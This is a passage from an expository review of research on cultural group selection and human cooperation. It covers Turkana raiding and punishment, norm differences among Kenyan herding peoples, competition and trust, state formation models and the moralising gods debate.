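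In response, Richerson and colleagues said that a single round of a game could hardly change habits acquired over a lifetime. They also thought that villages might be the relevant groups for sharing salt. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because some kind of group nearly always differs from its neighbours. Their example from Tanzania is more persuasive. The Sukuma and the Pimbwe lived in the same village, yet the Sukuma made some of the highest offers ever recorded in an ultimatum game and the Pimbwe made low ones. The Sukuma, an expanding people, also had an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lacked.

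Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila worked in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, where many peoples live side by side. They found that individuals cooperated mainly within small circles of trust, and that no group's way of life had displaced the others, although some groups were better off. Richerson and colleagues answered that several ways of organising a society may work equally well. Local groups can also withstand larger ones. For example, villagers on Lake Titicaca successfully defend fishing territories that Peruvian law does not recognise.

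Krasnow and Delton complained that after 30 years cultural group selection had mostly redescribed known facts, such as that people talk, punish and worship. Its defenders replied that Darwin had also begun by explaining known facts. But it was fair of Krasnow and Delton to ask the theory for predictions that their own approach does not make.

### Smith's verdict

In 2020, Smith reviewed the assumptions of cultural group selection and found some better supported than others. He accepted that cultural groups compete and that their norms and institutions affect the result. He was much less sure that groups stay different for the reasons the models assume. People do not seem to copy the majority, or punish whatever their group forbids, as readily as the theory requires. They judge norms and institutions and change them to suit themselves where they can.

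In his account this often benefits the group as well, because a person's own success depends on the group's, especially when groups are in conflict. He therefore left open how far cultural group selection, as its advocates currently describe it, explains human cooperation. His review weakens the theory's claims about conformity more than its claims about competition between groups. Rules that people have bargained over can differ between groups just as much as rules they have copied. If those differences affect which groups grow, cultural group selection still takes place, even though the differences arose from self-interest.

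### Repeated meetings and competing groups together

Both camps have usually treated reciprocity and competition between groups as alternatives. In 2024 Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Fehr argued in "Super-additive cooperation" that neither reliably produces cooperation alone, but the two together often do.

Efferson and his co-authors base their case against reciprocity on strategies that earlier models generally excluded. Most of those models allowed a player only to help or refuse. If players can help a little or a lot, some will give more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. Efferson's team calls this ambiguous reciprocity and found that it completely undermines cooperation in repeated meetings.

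A made-up example shows one way this can happen. Two players each have 100 units in every round, and whatever a player gives is worth twice as much to the partner. A generous player gives 60 units plus 40 per cent of what the partner gave in the previous round. An ambiguous player gives 30 units plus the same 40 per cent, and a stingy player gives only the 40 per cent. The table shows each row player's gain per round once giving has settled to a steady level, compared with a game in which nobody gives.

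| Player | With a generous partner | With an ambiguous partner | With a stingy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 100 | 43 | −14 |
| Ambiguous | 107 | 50 | −7 |
| Stingy | 114 | 57 | 0 |

With any partner, the less generous player earns about 7 units more. Ambiguous players therefore replace generous ones, stingy players replace ambiguous ones, and giving stops. Players who match their partner exactly can resist this, but generous players do just as well among them and may become common by chance, which lets giving start to decline.

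In the models, competition between groups also fails to produce large-scale cooperation on its own. Groups tend to remain too similar for competition to have much effect, and even when they differ, the more cooperative group may lose.

The example also suggests why combining repeated meetings with competition between groups can work. If players meet only once, someone who keeps everything earns 100 units more than someone who gives everything, and competition between groups has to make up for that difference. If they meet repeatedly, it has to make up for only 7 units, while a group of generous players still earns twice as much as a group of ambiguous ones. Efferson and his co-authors found that competition between groups can stop ambiguous reciprocity from eroding cooperation. The strategies that evolved were often generous towards the player's own group and ungenerous towards outsiders,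 but they responded to the partner's behaviour in both cases.

Efferson and his co-authors then ran an experiment in Papua New Guinea and found the same pattern. People reciprocated generously with members of their own group and ungenerously with members of another. The researchers concluded that human social motives had evolved under the joint influence of repeated meetings and competition between groups. But the participants could instead have learned different norms for dealing with their own people and with outsiders, in which case the pattern would reflect local history rather than instincts.

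## Tests in living societies, 2011 to 2026

The experiment in Papua New Guinea was a game, but among the Turkana, a herding people of northern Kenya, men can die cooperating. The Turkana have no chiefs who could order men to fight, yet raiding parties of several hundred warriors set out to take livestock from neighbouring peoples. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, puts each man's chance of dying on a raid at 1 per cent, so a man who went on 20 raids would have an 18 per cent chance of dying on one of them. Communities share much of what raiders win, including pasture and wells, so men who stay at home benefit too.

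### Cattle raids among the Turkana

If kinship and reciprocity alone explained human cooperation, raiding parties should be small and made up of relatives and friends. Mathew and Boyd (2011) tested this in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, using interviews with 118 men and a representative sample of 88 recent raids. The parties had several hundred members, who were generally neither kin nor everyday companions.

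At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43 per cent of raids, and in 45 per cent somebody behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment. The community fined such men or beat them, often after tying them to a tree. Men of the offender's age group, who have herded and raided together since their youth, usually do the beating.

Desertion is rarer than it may seem from the 43 per cent of raids that had at least one deserter. If a party has 300 men who decide independently, that figure implies about one deserter for every 530 men, or 0.6 per raid. Henrich and Boyd argue that weak conformity can sustain punishment, and their argument works best when lapses are rarer than one per group, as they seem to be here.

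The low rate of desertion could mean that the punishment works, or that most men want to go. Raiders come home with cattle, and Mathew's later paper, *Turkana warriors' call to arms* (2022), uses accounts of 54 battles to describe how leaders and exhortations bring together volunteers. Mathew and Boyd had no raids without the threat of punishment to compare against. They also recruited participants in a town near the ethnic border because raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous to work in, according to their paper's supporting information. These men may have cared more about cowardice than Turkana who lived farther from the enemy did.

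The most important finding for cultural group selection is that Turkana norms of warfare favour the whole people, then about half a million, at the expense of smaller groups such as clans, which could gain by raiding neighbouring clans. One would expect such norms if peoples with different norms had been competing.

Not all Turkana follow these norms. *From Raiders to Rustlers* describes the Ngoroko, a permanent group of raiders responsible for much of the violence among the Turkana. It traces their rise to changes in the age groups caused by colonial rule, markets, firearms and other pressures. If the age groups punish offenders, their weakening could explain why raids on other Turkana became more common.

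The state also takes part in these conflicts. In a doctoral thesis on fighting between Turkana and Samburu herders around Baragoi, Willis Okumu reports that political leaders mobilised people for revenge before massacres such as the one in November 2012, and that police reservists joined raids. Recent raids are therefore an imperfect model of warfare before states existed.

### Disapproval of those who don't punish

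In 2017 Mathew studied second-order free riders, who fight bravely but leave the punishing to others. She told Turkana adults about an imaginary warrior who sees another man behave like a coward. In some versions the warrior punishes the coward appropriately. In others he does nothing, punishes too harshly or punishes an innocent man. Participants then answered seven questions, including whether the warrior had done wrong and whether they would criticise him, refuse to help him or refuse a marriage with his family.

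Participants disapproved far more of the man who did nothing than of the one who punished appropriately, and even more of excessive or undeserved punishment. They found retaliation more acceptable from a man who had been punished unjustly. They also objected to anyone who punished without consulting others or who did not belong to the group responsible for punishing.

Each version had only 38 to 70 participants, and the statistical tests seem to treat each participant's seven answers as separate observations. That exaggerates the certainty of the results, but the differences are large enough to pass a stricter test.

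The restrictions on punishers help to explain why the Turkana do not have the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and his colleagues found in Athens and Muscat. A Turkana man who beats a brave warrior is a wrongdoer. Mathew suggests that such rules may decay where courts and police have taken over punishment, and that this could be why city students in experiments punish people who cooperate. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had explained collective punishment by its lighter burden on each punisher. The Turkana also consider punishment legitimate only if it is collective.

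However, Mathew heard of no actual case in which the Turkana punished someone for failing to punish. She thinks such failures may be rare or hard to notice, or that the threat of a worse reputation may be enough to prevent them. Both explanations would fit Henrich and Boyd's calculation, in which people gain so little by neglecting a higher-order duty that slight pressure is enough to prevent it. But what people say about an imaginary warrior is weak evidence of how strong that pressure is in practice.

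*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) uses the Turkana to illustrate a stage between private promises and modern contracts, in which third parties punish in an organised way but there is no publicly funded police force. This matches Guala's account of small societies. The Turkana are a further case, in which such punishment supports cooperation among hundreds of men, most of whom are not close to each other.

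### Norms and strangers among four Kenyan peoples

Handley and Mathew then tested a prediction about the scale of cooperation. If competition between groups shapes norms, people should be most willing to cooperate with those whose norms are like their own. For example, a people that forbids stealing animals from anyone who shares its norms will lose fewer animals to internal theft than a people that forbids stealing only from relatives. Over time, the second people should shrink, lose members to the first or adopt its norm.

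The study sampled 759 people from the Turkana and three neighbouring peoples, the Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who all herd in the same dry country and compete for pasture and water. The participants came from nine clans, three of them Turkana and two from each of the other peoples. The Turkana participants also came from three territorial sections, which have their own grazing rights. Members of the same clan can belong to different sections.

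To measure cultural differences, Handley and Mathew asked participants whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, covering cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life and customs that mark group membership. They had started with 170 statements and removed those that people found hard to understand or irrelevant. They calculated F_ST for each statement and averaged the results. The table illustrates the lowest and highest averages, each with a pair of groups that differ over a single statement, and gives the ratio of benefit to cost that altruism would need.

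| Groups compared | Cultural F_ST | Equivalent to agreement of | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clans or sections of one people, lowest | 0.002 | 52% and 48% | 500 |
| Clans or sections of one people, highest | 0.058 | 62% and 38% | 17 |
| Two peoples, lowest | 0.087 | 65% and 35% | 11 |
| Two peoples, highest | 0.215 | 73% and 27% | 5 |

The four peoples differ at least as much as neighbouring countries do in the World Values Survey. Even the most different clans within one people are more alike than the two most similar peoples, so competition between peoples has more variation to act on than competition between clans.

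To measure cooperation, Handley and Mathew used 16 short stories in which one character could help or harm a stranger. Twelve were about helping, such as sharing a well, and four were about harm, such as stealing animals. The stranger came from the character's own clan, from another clan of the same people, or from a neighbouring people. The Turkana also heard about strangers from their own or another section. Each participant heard about only one kind of stranger and said whether the character had acted rightly.

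People endorsed cooperation less as the cultural distance (F_ST) between their group and the stranger's grew. In the regression, each rise of 0.1 in F_ST cuts the odds of endorsement to about an eighth. For example, if 87 per cent endorsed helping at an F_ST of 0.05, about 47 per cent would at 0.15. The pattern held in all the clans and sections and all 16 stories.

Cooperation varied with the story. People were most willing to share relief food with a hungry woman and to help an injured man reach hospital, even when the woman or man belonged to another people. They were least willing to let a stranger sell their cow in town and bring back the money. The Borana in the sample, who are strongly influenced by Islam and its ethos of giving, were the most generous to other peoples. Handley and Mathew see this as a hint that religious groups may compete as well.

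### Distance, raiding and the Rendille

Cultural differences among these groups, measured by F_ST, have a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance, so the two share about 86 per cent of their variation. In a regression that included both, F_ST had a strong effect and distance almost none. Handley and Mathew take this as evidence against the mismatch hypothesis, under which distance should matter because people who live near each other are more likely to know each other. But with so little independent variation, a regression can easily attribute an effect of both variables to only one.

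They answer this by looking at each type of norm separately. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were the least closely correlated with distance (0.63). Group markers were the only other type with a significant effect, which was much weaker. Norms of war are plausibly under the strongest selection where raids decide who gets the pasture. But two of the stories are also about taking livestock, so part of the link may come from asking about raiding twice.

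A bigger weakness is that the regression assigned the same F_ST value, the average of all six pairs of peoples, to everyone who judged help for a stranger from an unnamed neighbouring people. The analysis therefore mainly compares strangers from one's own clan, from other clans or sections, and from other peoples. Cooperation falls at the border between peoples, where norms differ most, but language, marriage ties and a history of raids also change there, and any of them could explain the fall. Cooperation may also make norms more similar, since people who marry, trade and herd together have more chances to learn each other's norms.

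The prediction failed in the one case that involved a named people, when the Rendille heard about the Samburu. Both Rendille clans more often approved of helping Samburu than of helping members of another Rendille clan, although they shared more norms with the other clan. Kenya has about 60,000 Rendille and 250,000 Samburu, and the Rendille depend on the friendship of their stronger neighbours. Handley and Mathew suggest that the elders may have deliberated about how to treat the Samburu. This is close to Singh, Glowacki and Wrangham's view that rules are bargains among people who know what they want.

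Handley and Mathew doubt that such bargaining can explain the general pattern. In one Turkana section, raids cause 20 per cent of all male deaths and half of deaths among adult men. The herders know this, and their elders sometimes try to make peace. Yet the norms encourage raids on other peoples and discourage raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. If people made the rules that suited them, they would presumably extend the ban on raiding to neighbouring peoples.

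The argument is persuasive, but peace also requires the other side to keep its word. Elders may promise restraint but be unable to stop their neighbours' young men from fighting. Within one people, the same age groups and clans can punish offenders on both sides of a quarrel. Peace within a people and war with outsiders could therefore result from how far punishment extends, even if peoples had never replaced one another. Cultural group selection could still explain how punishment came to extend across a whole people.

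The stories measure what people approve of, which may be more generous than what they do. This is less of a problem for testing a theory about norms than for testing one about behaviour. Handley and Mathew also accept that their data cannot separate norms that competition spread directly from norms that people invented because earlier competition had shaped their psychology.

### Competition between firms

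Researchers rarely see a clan die out during a study, but firms fail often. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, reasoned that if competition between groups sustains cooperation, people who work in more competitive industries should be more cooperative. They measured cooperativeness with the standard survey question of whether most people can be trusted. In laboratory studies, the answers reflect both how trustworthy people expect others to be and how trustworthy they are themselves.

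One study first compared 614 American workers surveyed in 2004. It counted an industry as competitive if firms outside the 50 largest made a large share of its sales. The estimated slope of 0.191 implies that if the 50 largest firms make 80 per cent of sales in one industry and 30 per cent in another, about 10 percentage points more workers in the second industry trust other people, after allowing for their personal and economic circumstances. The link between competition and trust was strongest among people who had probably worked longest. But trusting people might also choose different jobs from less trusting people, which could explain some of the link.

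To get closer to cause and effect, Francois and colleagues studied changes in American banking law. From the 1970s onwards, states at different times let in banks from other states. Credit became easier to obtain, and more firms opened and closed. Trust had not been rising before the reforms, and it did not change in the first three years after them. From the fourth year, the share of people who said they trusted others grew by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year. A German survey that followed the same people over time gave a similar result for workers whose industries became more competitive.

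Because the dates differed between states, a national trend is an unlikely cause. But besides increasing competition, easier credit may have made people more prosperous or more secure, which could have raised trust without any firm driving out another.

The French laboratory experiment removed this problem. Participants played a public goods game in which a group received its return only if it had contributed at least as much as another group chosen at random. Contributions were higher than in the ordinary game and did not decline from round to round. Afterwards, participants expressed more trust in people generally.

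Self-interest can explain why people contribute more when groups compete. In Fehr and Gächter's game, four players who each give 10 of their 20 units end up with 26 each. Without competition, a player who gives only 9 while the others give 10 ends up with 26.6. If his group is competing with one that contributed 40, it loses its whole return and he ends up with 11. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a similar experiment in which groups changed every round. Competition still raised contributions sharply, and earnings rose too. The paper's explanation is that competition aligns individual and group interests.

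Neither experiment lasted long enough for a norm to spread between groups. The trust that participants expressed after the French game is more interesting, because it concerned people outside the laboratory. Francois and colleagues thought it implausible that such a short experience would have permanent effects, but suggested that years of similar competition at work might.

They also argued that cooperation can persist only where groups keep competing, because free riders always threaten it. That is true of altruism, but not of norms that fines or conformity already keep stable. The firm study is therefore a good test of whether competition makes people more cooperative, but not of equilibrium selection.

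Selection among firms would have to act partly on practices that outsiders cannot easily see. Francois and colleagues cite the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who described a firm as a store of tacit knowledge that is hard for outsiders to copy. The bookkeeping of a Maine lobster gang is an example. If habits of cooperation at work are equally hard to see, they should spread mainly because the firms that have them grow. The American surveys recorded what workers believe, not which firms grew, so they cannot show whether this happened.

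### Villages of the same people

In 2011 Lamba and the anthropologist Ruth Mace challenged the claim that peoples differ in their norms of cooperation. They reported that 4 per cent of the variation in contributions to a public goods game lay between villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa. They considered this similar to the 12 per cent that Henrich's team had found between societies in the ultimatum game, and therefore suspected that demography and ecology explained much of the variation that others had called cultural.

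Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* that 12 per cent is three times 4 per cent. They also denied having sampled mostly one village per society. Two or more communities had taken part in 8 of the 15 societies in the first phase of their project and in 11 of the 16 in the second. This let them split the variation in the second phase into variation between societies and variation between communities of the same society.

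| Measure | Between societies | Between communities of one society |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in the dictator game | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Offers when a bystander can punish | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Lowest offer accepted, ultimatum game | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer a bystander leaves unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% |

On all five measures, societies differ from one another much more than communities within the same society do. The gap is widest for the two punishment measures, for which Lamba and Mace had no comparable data.

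Another figure in the reply supports its opponents' case. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, 27 per cent of the variation in a public goods game was between villages, compared with 13 per cent in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues concluded that a public goods game would also have shown about twice as much variation between societies, or six times Lamba and Mace's 4 per cent. But the 27 per cent between Tsimane villages is more than the share between whole societies in three of the five rows above. Neighbouring villages can evidently differ as much in their contributions to a common project as distant peoples do in other games.

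Comparisons of neighbouring peoples have also given mixed results. The Au and the Gnau of New Guinea live 1.5 kilometres apart and speak different languages, but made similar offers in the ultimatum game. In the Ecuadorian Amazon, members of two peoples living in the same village made quite different offers.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as culture. Henrich and colleagues argue that norms can adapt to local conditions, so a link between cooperation and ecology does not rule out a cultural cause. They add that when a game doesn't remind people of a particular norm, kinship, age and self-interest can have more influence on how they play. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that a correlation between cooperation and village size or wealth can't show whether the cause is cultural.

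Later studies have found such correlations within other peoples. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* reports that cooperation in games with 720 people in 36 villages varied with how many women move away when they marry. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* reports a result contrary to a simple account of large-scale cooperation, but notes that other field studies have found more cooperation in larger groups. An analysis of experiments in 18 countries found no significant effect of group size.

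### Camps of foragers

Foragers are a harder case for group selection of any kind because their groups are so impermanent. In a study of 32 foraging societies, most members of a camp were not close relatives, and people move between camps so often that they may deal with hundreds or thousands of others over a lifetime. Migliano and Vinicius start from these findings in *Hunter-Gatherer Sociality and the Origins of Human Normative Thinking*.

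When Hadza in Tanzania played a public goods game, members of the same camp contributed similar amounts, but contributions differed widely between camps. Friends tended to give similar amounts, and so did friends of friends. Closeness in the social network mattered about as much as kinship or living nearby.

Generous people may have sought each other out, as partner choice predicts, or people may have adjusted to the camp they lived in. Coren Apicella and colleagues followed Hadza camps over several years and reported in 2018 that camps continued to differ in generosity even though people constantly moved between them. Each person's generosity changed over time, and the best predictor of it was how much their current campmates gave. This is roughly what would be expected if migrants learn local norms, but people who return what they receive would show the same pattern. It is also unclear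 what a successful camp would pass on, or to whom, if its membership changes completely within a few years.

Evidence from the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, points more towards reciprocity. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that reciprocal cooperation depended on how stable a person's camp was. The researchers used a game in which players divided resources among people they knew, and found that behaviour in the game matched real cooperation. Behaviour in anonymous games has mostly not matched real cooperation in small societies, so many of the results in the table above call for caution. Smith and others later found that need was a better predictor of who received resources among the Agta than the pairing of cooperators with cooperators. Helping people in need works as insurance if those short of food now can help later, and it does not require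 competition between camps.

Handley and Mathew think the herders they studied, who raid each other for land and animals, are a good guide to how groups interacted for much of human history. Migliano and Vinicius disagree. They point out that signs of war are scarce before about 14,000 years ago, while people were already trading over long distances more than 180,000 years ago. They also cite Mark Dyble's 2021 calculation that Australian forager groups would be seven times more different genetically than they are if they had fought as often as Choi and Bowles's theory requires.

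Migliano and Vinicius propose that the first norms regulated how people shared food and knowledge within groups, and later how groups traded with each other. About 200 Bayaka foragers in central Africa together knew 35 medicinal plants, but the average person knew no more than 20 and nobody knew all 35. People who depend on each other's knowledge need rules about sharing it.

This is an argument against war as the origin of human cooperation, and a strong one against Choi and Bowles. It is less damaging to cultural group selection, which can also work through imitation and migration. People who move freely between camps can choose the better-run ones and take good rules with them. But without raids and conquests, the theory loses its clearest examples. Because there are no lasting groups to compare, nobody has shown that camps with better rules grew at the expense of others.

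### Individuals across a border, and groups

Even when two peoples fight each other, many individuals on each side would help a stranger from the other. *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* (Van Lange and Bergmann, 2026) reviews decades of experiments to explain this contrast.

People cooperate readily in pairs, especially when it takes little sacrifice. When people choose from two green apples and one red one, knowing that someone else will choose next, about 70 per cent take a green apple so that the next person still has a choice. Many also cooperate when the sacrifice is substantial. Van Lange and Bergmann argue that it is easier to return a favour, feel empathy and feel safe with one person than with a group.

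They argue that cooperation between groups often never starts, because people begin with a vague mistrust of outsiders and favour their own group. The outsiders notice this and do the same, which gives each side evidence for its mistrust. If the two groups also compete for something, such as pasture, mistrust can turn into hostility.

Handley and Mathew's stories are about individuals, since each has one person meeting one stranger. The stranger's group mattered least in the stories that aroused the most sympathy, about the hungry woman and the injured man. The failed peace treaties were between groups, so a Turkana herder may approve of helping a wounded Samburu and still join a raid on the Samburu.

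Van Lange and Bergmann's account predicts the same drop in cooperation at the border between peoples without requiring norms to have spread through competition. It explains the size of the group inside the border less well, because mistrust of outsiders does not explain why the Turkana count nearly a million people, most of whom they will never meet, as insiders whose cattle they should not raid.

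## States and religions as tests, 2013 to 2026

The Turkana have no state, yet they count nearly a million people as insiders. Over the last 10,000 years, other societies have grown from hundreds or a few thousand members to hundreds of millions, almost all of them organised as states. If competition between groups explains this growth, large states should have arisen first where competition was most intense. Peter Turchin, who had objected that New Guinea clans were too small a unit, turned this prediction into a simulation with Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets.

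### A simulated Old World

"War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies" (2013) covers Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Its model divides the map into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each square with farming starts as a small independent state.

A square can acquire institutions that help a large state hold together, such as a professional bureaucracy. Because these take resources to maintain, squares lose them more easily than they gain them. States attack their neighbours, and larger states with more of these institutions tend to win, although mountains help defenders. A successful attacker annexes the square it attacked and sometimes imposes its own institutions there. Large states can break up, but these institutions make this less likely.

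In the model, horse warfare, first with chariots and then with cavalry, starts in squares next to the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards. Better military technology makes the model's conquerors more likely to replace the losers' institutions with their own.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that in each generation 2 per cent of the squares with an institution lose it, and 0.1 per cent of those without it invent it. Without war, about 5 per cent of squares have it in the long run. Now suppose that conquest also spreads it, increasing the number of squares that have it by a fixed percentage per generation while it is rare.

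| Growth through conquest, per generation | Squares with the institution in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 80% |

The institution becomes common only when conquest spreads it faster than squares lose it. Intense warfare can therefore spread it across whole regions, but most of the map remains without it when warfare is mild.

Turchin and his co-authors compared the simulated map with a historical map of how often each square had belonged to a large state. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, but only 16 per cent when they removed the spread of military technology.

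This is strong evidence that horse warfare helped determine where large states arose. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because the historical map shows only which squares belonged to large states. A model in which cavalry just made conquest easier might also fit the map. Counting squares also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because a single state can fill many of them. The Roman Empire at its height would fill about 500.

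Later work by the same group and others is consistent with these findings. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) found that both factors predicted where large societies formed. James Bennett's simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* added confederations of steppe nomads and reproduced much of the rise and fall of large Old World states over 3,000 years.

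### Rival causes of large states

The 2013 simulation tested one theory against a weaker version of itself. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared that theory with its rivals. It used data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, taken from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record the features of past societies century by century.

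"Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity" (2022) measured social complexity by a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. It then tested which of 17 features of a society in one century predicted its complexity in the next, trying more than 100,000 combinations of those features.

| Proposed cause | What the researchers measured | Result in the best models |
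|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yields, and years since farming began | Predicts all three measures |
| War between societies | Variety of military technology; iron and cavalry | Predicts all three measures |
| Public works and trade | Infrastructure, irrigation, markets, money | Never included |
| Class rule | Social classes, cereal crops, human sacrifice | Weak; cereals have the wrong sign |
| Moralising gods | Score for beliefs in supernatural punishment | Included once; weak and negative |

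Iron and cavalry were the strongest predictor. The published equation for a society's size, S, shows how they work:

S(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2·S − 0.04·S² + 0.10·A + 0.00002·L + 0.16·H

A is the yield in tons per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming began. H is 0 for societies without iron and cavalry and 2 for those with both. S is on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one unit means a society about ten times as large.

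If nothing else changes, a society that harvests 1 ton per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years settles at an S of about 4.6 without iron and cavalry, and at 6.0 with both. Because S is logarithmic, the society with both ends up almost 30 times as large. It covers about two thirds of the increase in S in four centuries. Turchin and colleagues report that the largest empires in each part of Eurasia arose three or four centuries after cavalry did.

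Farming was necessary for large states but not sufficient. Of the regions where it was common by 500 BCE, 23 per cent had produced no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE.

Stateless people on the steppe invented cavalry, so large states cannot have caused its invention, which helps separate cause from effect. But that happened only once, and cavalry then spread across a connected continent along with trade goods, writing and religions, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs.

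The Americas provide a partial test. The Aztecs had good weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but they had to move troops and supplies on foot and controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. After the Spanish brought horses, the Comanche came to dominate the southern Great Plains. The Inca are the hardest case to explain. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Inca had llamas to carry loads, but the historian Walter Scheidel doubts that llamas can explain such a large and diverse empire. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026) accuses Turchin and colleagues of glossing over the problem.

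### Gods who watch

Religion could help strangers cooperate if they believe a god sees what their neighbours cannot. On the canal with a thousand farmers, idling saves a farmer 0.995 units of grain. If he believes a god is 10 per cent likely to take 10 units from him for idling, he expects to do better by working. Nobody has to collect a fine, so there are no second-order free riders.

Ara Norenzayan and colleagues built a theory on this idea in "The Cultural Evolution of Prosocial Religions" (2016). As Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues summarise it in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (2021), religious belief began as a by-product of ordinary habits of thought, such as seeing purposes in nature and treating minds as separate from bodies. Some groups came to believe in gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing, and these groups could cooperate on a larger scale, so they grew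 and expanded. Competition between groups gradually combined such beliefs with rituals and other practices into organised religions.

The theory also has to explain why people keep believing when idle farmers prosper. Norenzayan and his co-authors emphasise displays of faith that require sacrifice, such as fasting, which persuade others, especially children, that the believer is sincere.

In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested whether people with such beliefs treat strangers more fairly. They recruited 591 people in eight communities, including the Hadza, villagers in Fiji and Vanuatu, and people in Siberia, Brazil and Mauritius. Each participant had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each throw, the participant silently chose a cup. If the die showed one colour, the participant was supposed to put a coin in the chosen cup, and if it showed the other colour, in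 the other cup.

In one game, participants divided coins between a cup for themselves and a cup for a distant stranger of the same religion. In the other, the cups were for a local believer and a distant one. No individual could be caught cheating, because no one else knew which cup the participant had chosen. But honest players would put 15 coins into each cup on average, and the average for 591 honest players would almost always be within about 0.2 coins of 15.

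People who believed their moralising god was more punishing and knew more about human thoughts and deeds gave more coins to the distant strangers. The theory predicts this, since a religion that spans many villages needs its members to deal fairly with fellow believers they have never met.

The role of morality is less clear. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), an analysis of 15 cultures, reports no reliable link between believing that a god cares about morality and cooperating with distant believers. Believing that a god is punishing or knowing was generally linked to more cooperation. Believing in a god with all three traits had no detectable extra effect, although the study may have been too small to find one.

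These studies compare living people, so they cannot show whether believing in strict gods makes people fairer or whether fairer people tend to imagine their gods as strict. Other experiments have found that secular reminders of morality can work as well as religious ones. None of these experiments tested whether groups with such gods outcompeted groups without them, which requires historical evidence.

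### The retracted paper

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, used Seshat data on 414 societies in 30 regions to test whether moralising gods or complex societies came first. They concluded that moralising gods usually appeared only after a society had passed about a million people. If so, such gods could not have helped societies reach that size, though they might have helped hold together multi-ethnic empires. Shared rituals generally appeared before moralising gods.

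In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Bret Beheim and colleagues identified a serious problem with the 2019 analysis. It had counted all missing data on belief in moralising gods as evidence that such beliefs were absent. This information was missing for 61 per cent of the data points, most of them from societies of fewer than a million people.

Suppose a valley's population grows from 10,000 to 100,000 and then to 2 million, and its people start to write only at the last stage. Their first texts mention a god who punishes thieves. If the earlier stages are coded as "absent", the god seems to arrive after the growth, but people may have feared him when there were only 10,000 of them. In the analysis, moralising gods generally appeared no earlier than writing, and the middle Yellow River valley in China was the only region where they were known to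 be absent before they were known to be present.

When Beheim and colleagues used only the known cases, or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, the result reversed, and moralising gods came before increases in complexity. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply by one of the original paper's authors, argues that this reversal was also a mistake, because conquest or contact had brought such gods to some regions from societies that were already complex. The objection matters because conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods to half of the 12 regions in the main comparison.

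According to Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, the authors retracted the paper in 2021 after their reanalysis weakened its conclusions. The missing data do not show that the opposite order is right, and for most early societies nobody knows the order.

### The reanalyses

The Seshat team then collected new data. In their 2021 reanalysis, Turchin and colleagues scored seven features, such as whether punishment was certain and whether it applied to rulers, rather than only recording whether moralising gods were present. A religion with all seven features scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score.

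Egypt reached high scores nearly 2,000 years before anywhere else. Mesopotamia and northern India followed in the middle of the first millennium BCE, and most other regions after 1 CE.

The team also changed how it handled missing data. If scholars knew that a belief was absent at one date, the researchers assumed it had been absent earlier too, unless there were signs of conquest, migration or other rapid change. They then ran the analysis without such assumptions, dropping the unknown cases. Neither approach solves the problem, because the first relies on a guess about societies that left no texts, and the second leaves mostly later and better-documented societies, which provide little evidence of how small societies grew.

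Turchin and colleagues concluded that war, supported by productive farming, had driven both moralising religion and the growth of complexity, and that moralising religion had not driven that growth. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) also confirmed the retracted paper's main finding, using expanded data and new methods. When other scholars proposed different measures, the team replied in *Big Gods and big science* that these were too similar to its own to change the outcome.

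A 2015 study from outside Seshat partly conflicts with its results. Joseph Watts and colleagues used the family tree of Austronesian languages to reconstruct the history of Pacific and Southeast Asian peoples. They found that belief in a high god concerned with morality did not precede political complexity, but that a broader belief in supernatural punishment did. This supports theories that require only a watchful ancestor or spirit over those that require a single high god. However, such reconstructions are sensitive to assumptions about the family tree.

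The Seshat result counts against Norenzayan's theory but not necessarily against cultural group selection. If war favoured moralising religions, competition between groups may have spread them, for example by making armies more loyal. But the same team found that these religions did not predict later growth, so it is unclear what advantage they gave in war. Rulers may also have adopted them to justify their own power, or spread them through conquests won for other reasons.

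### Rule by force

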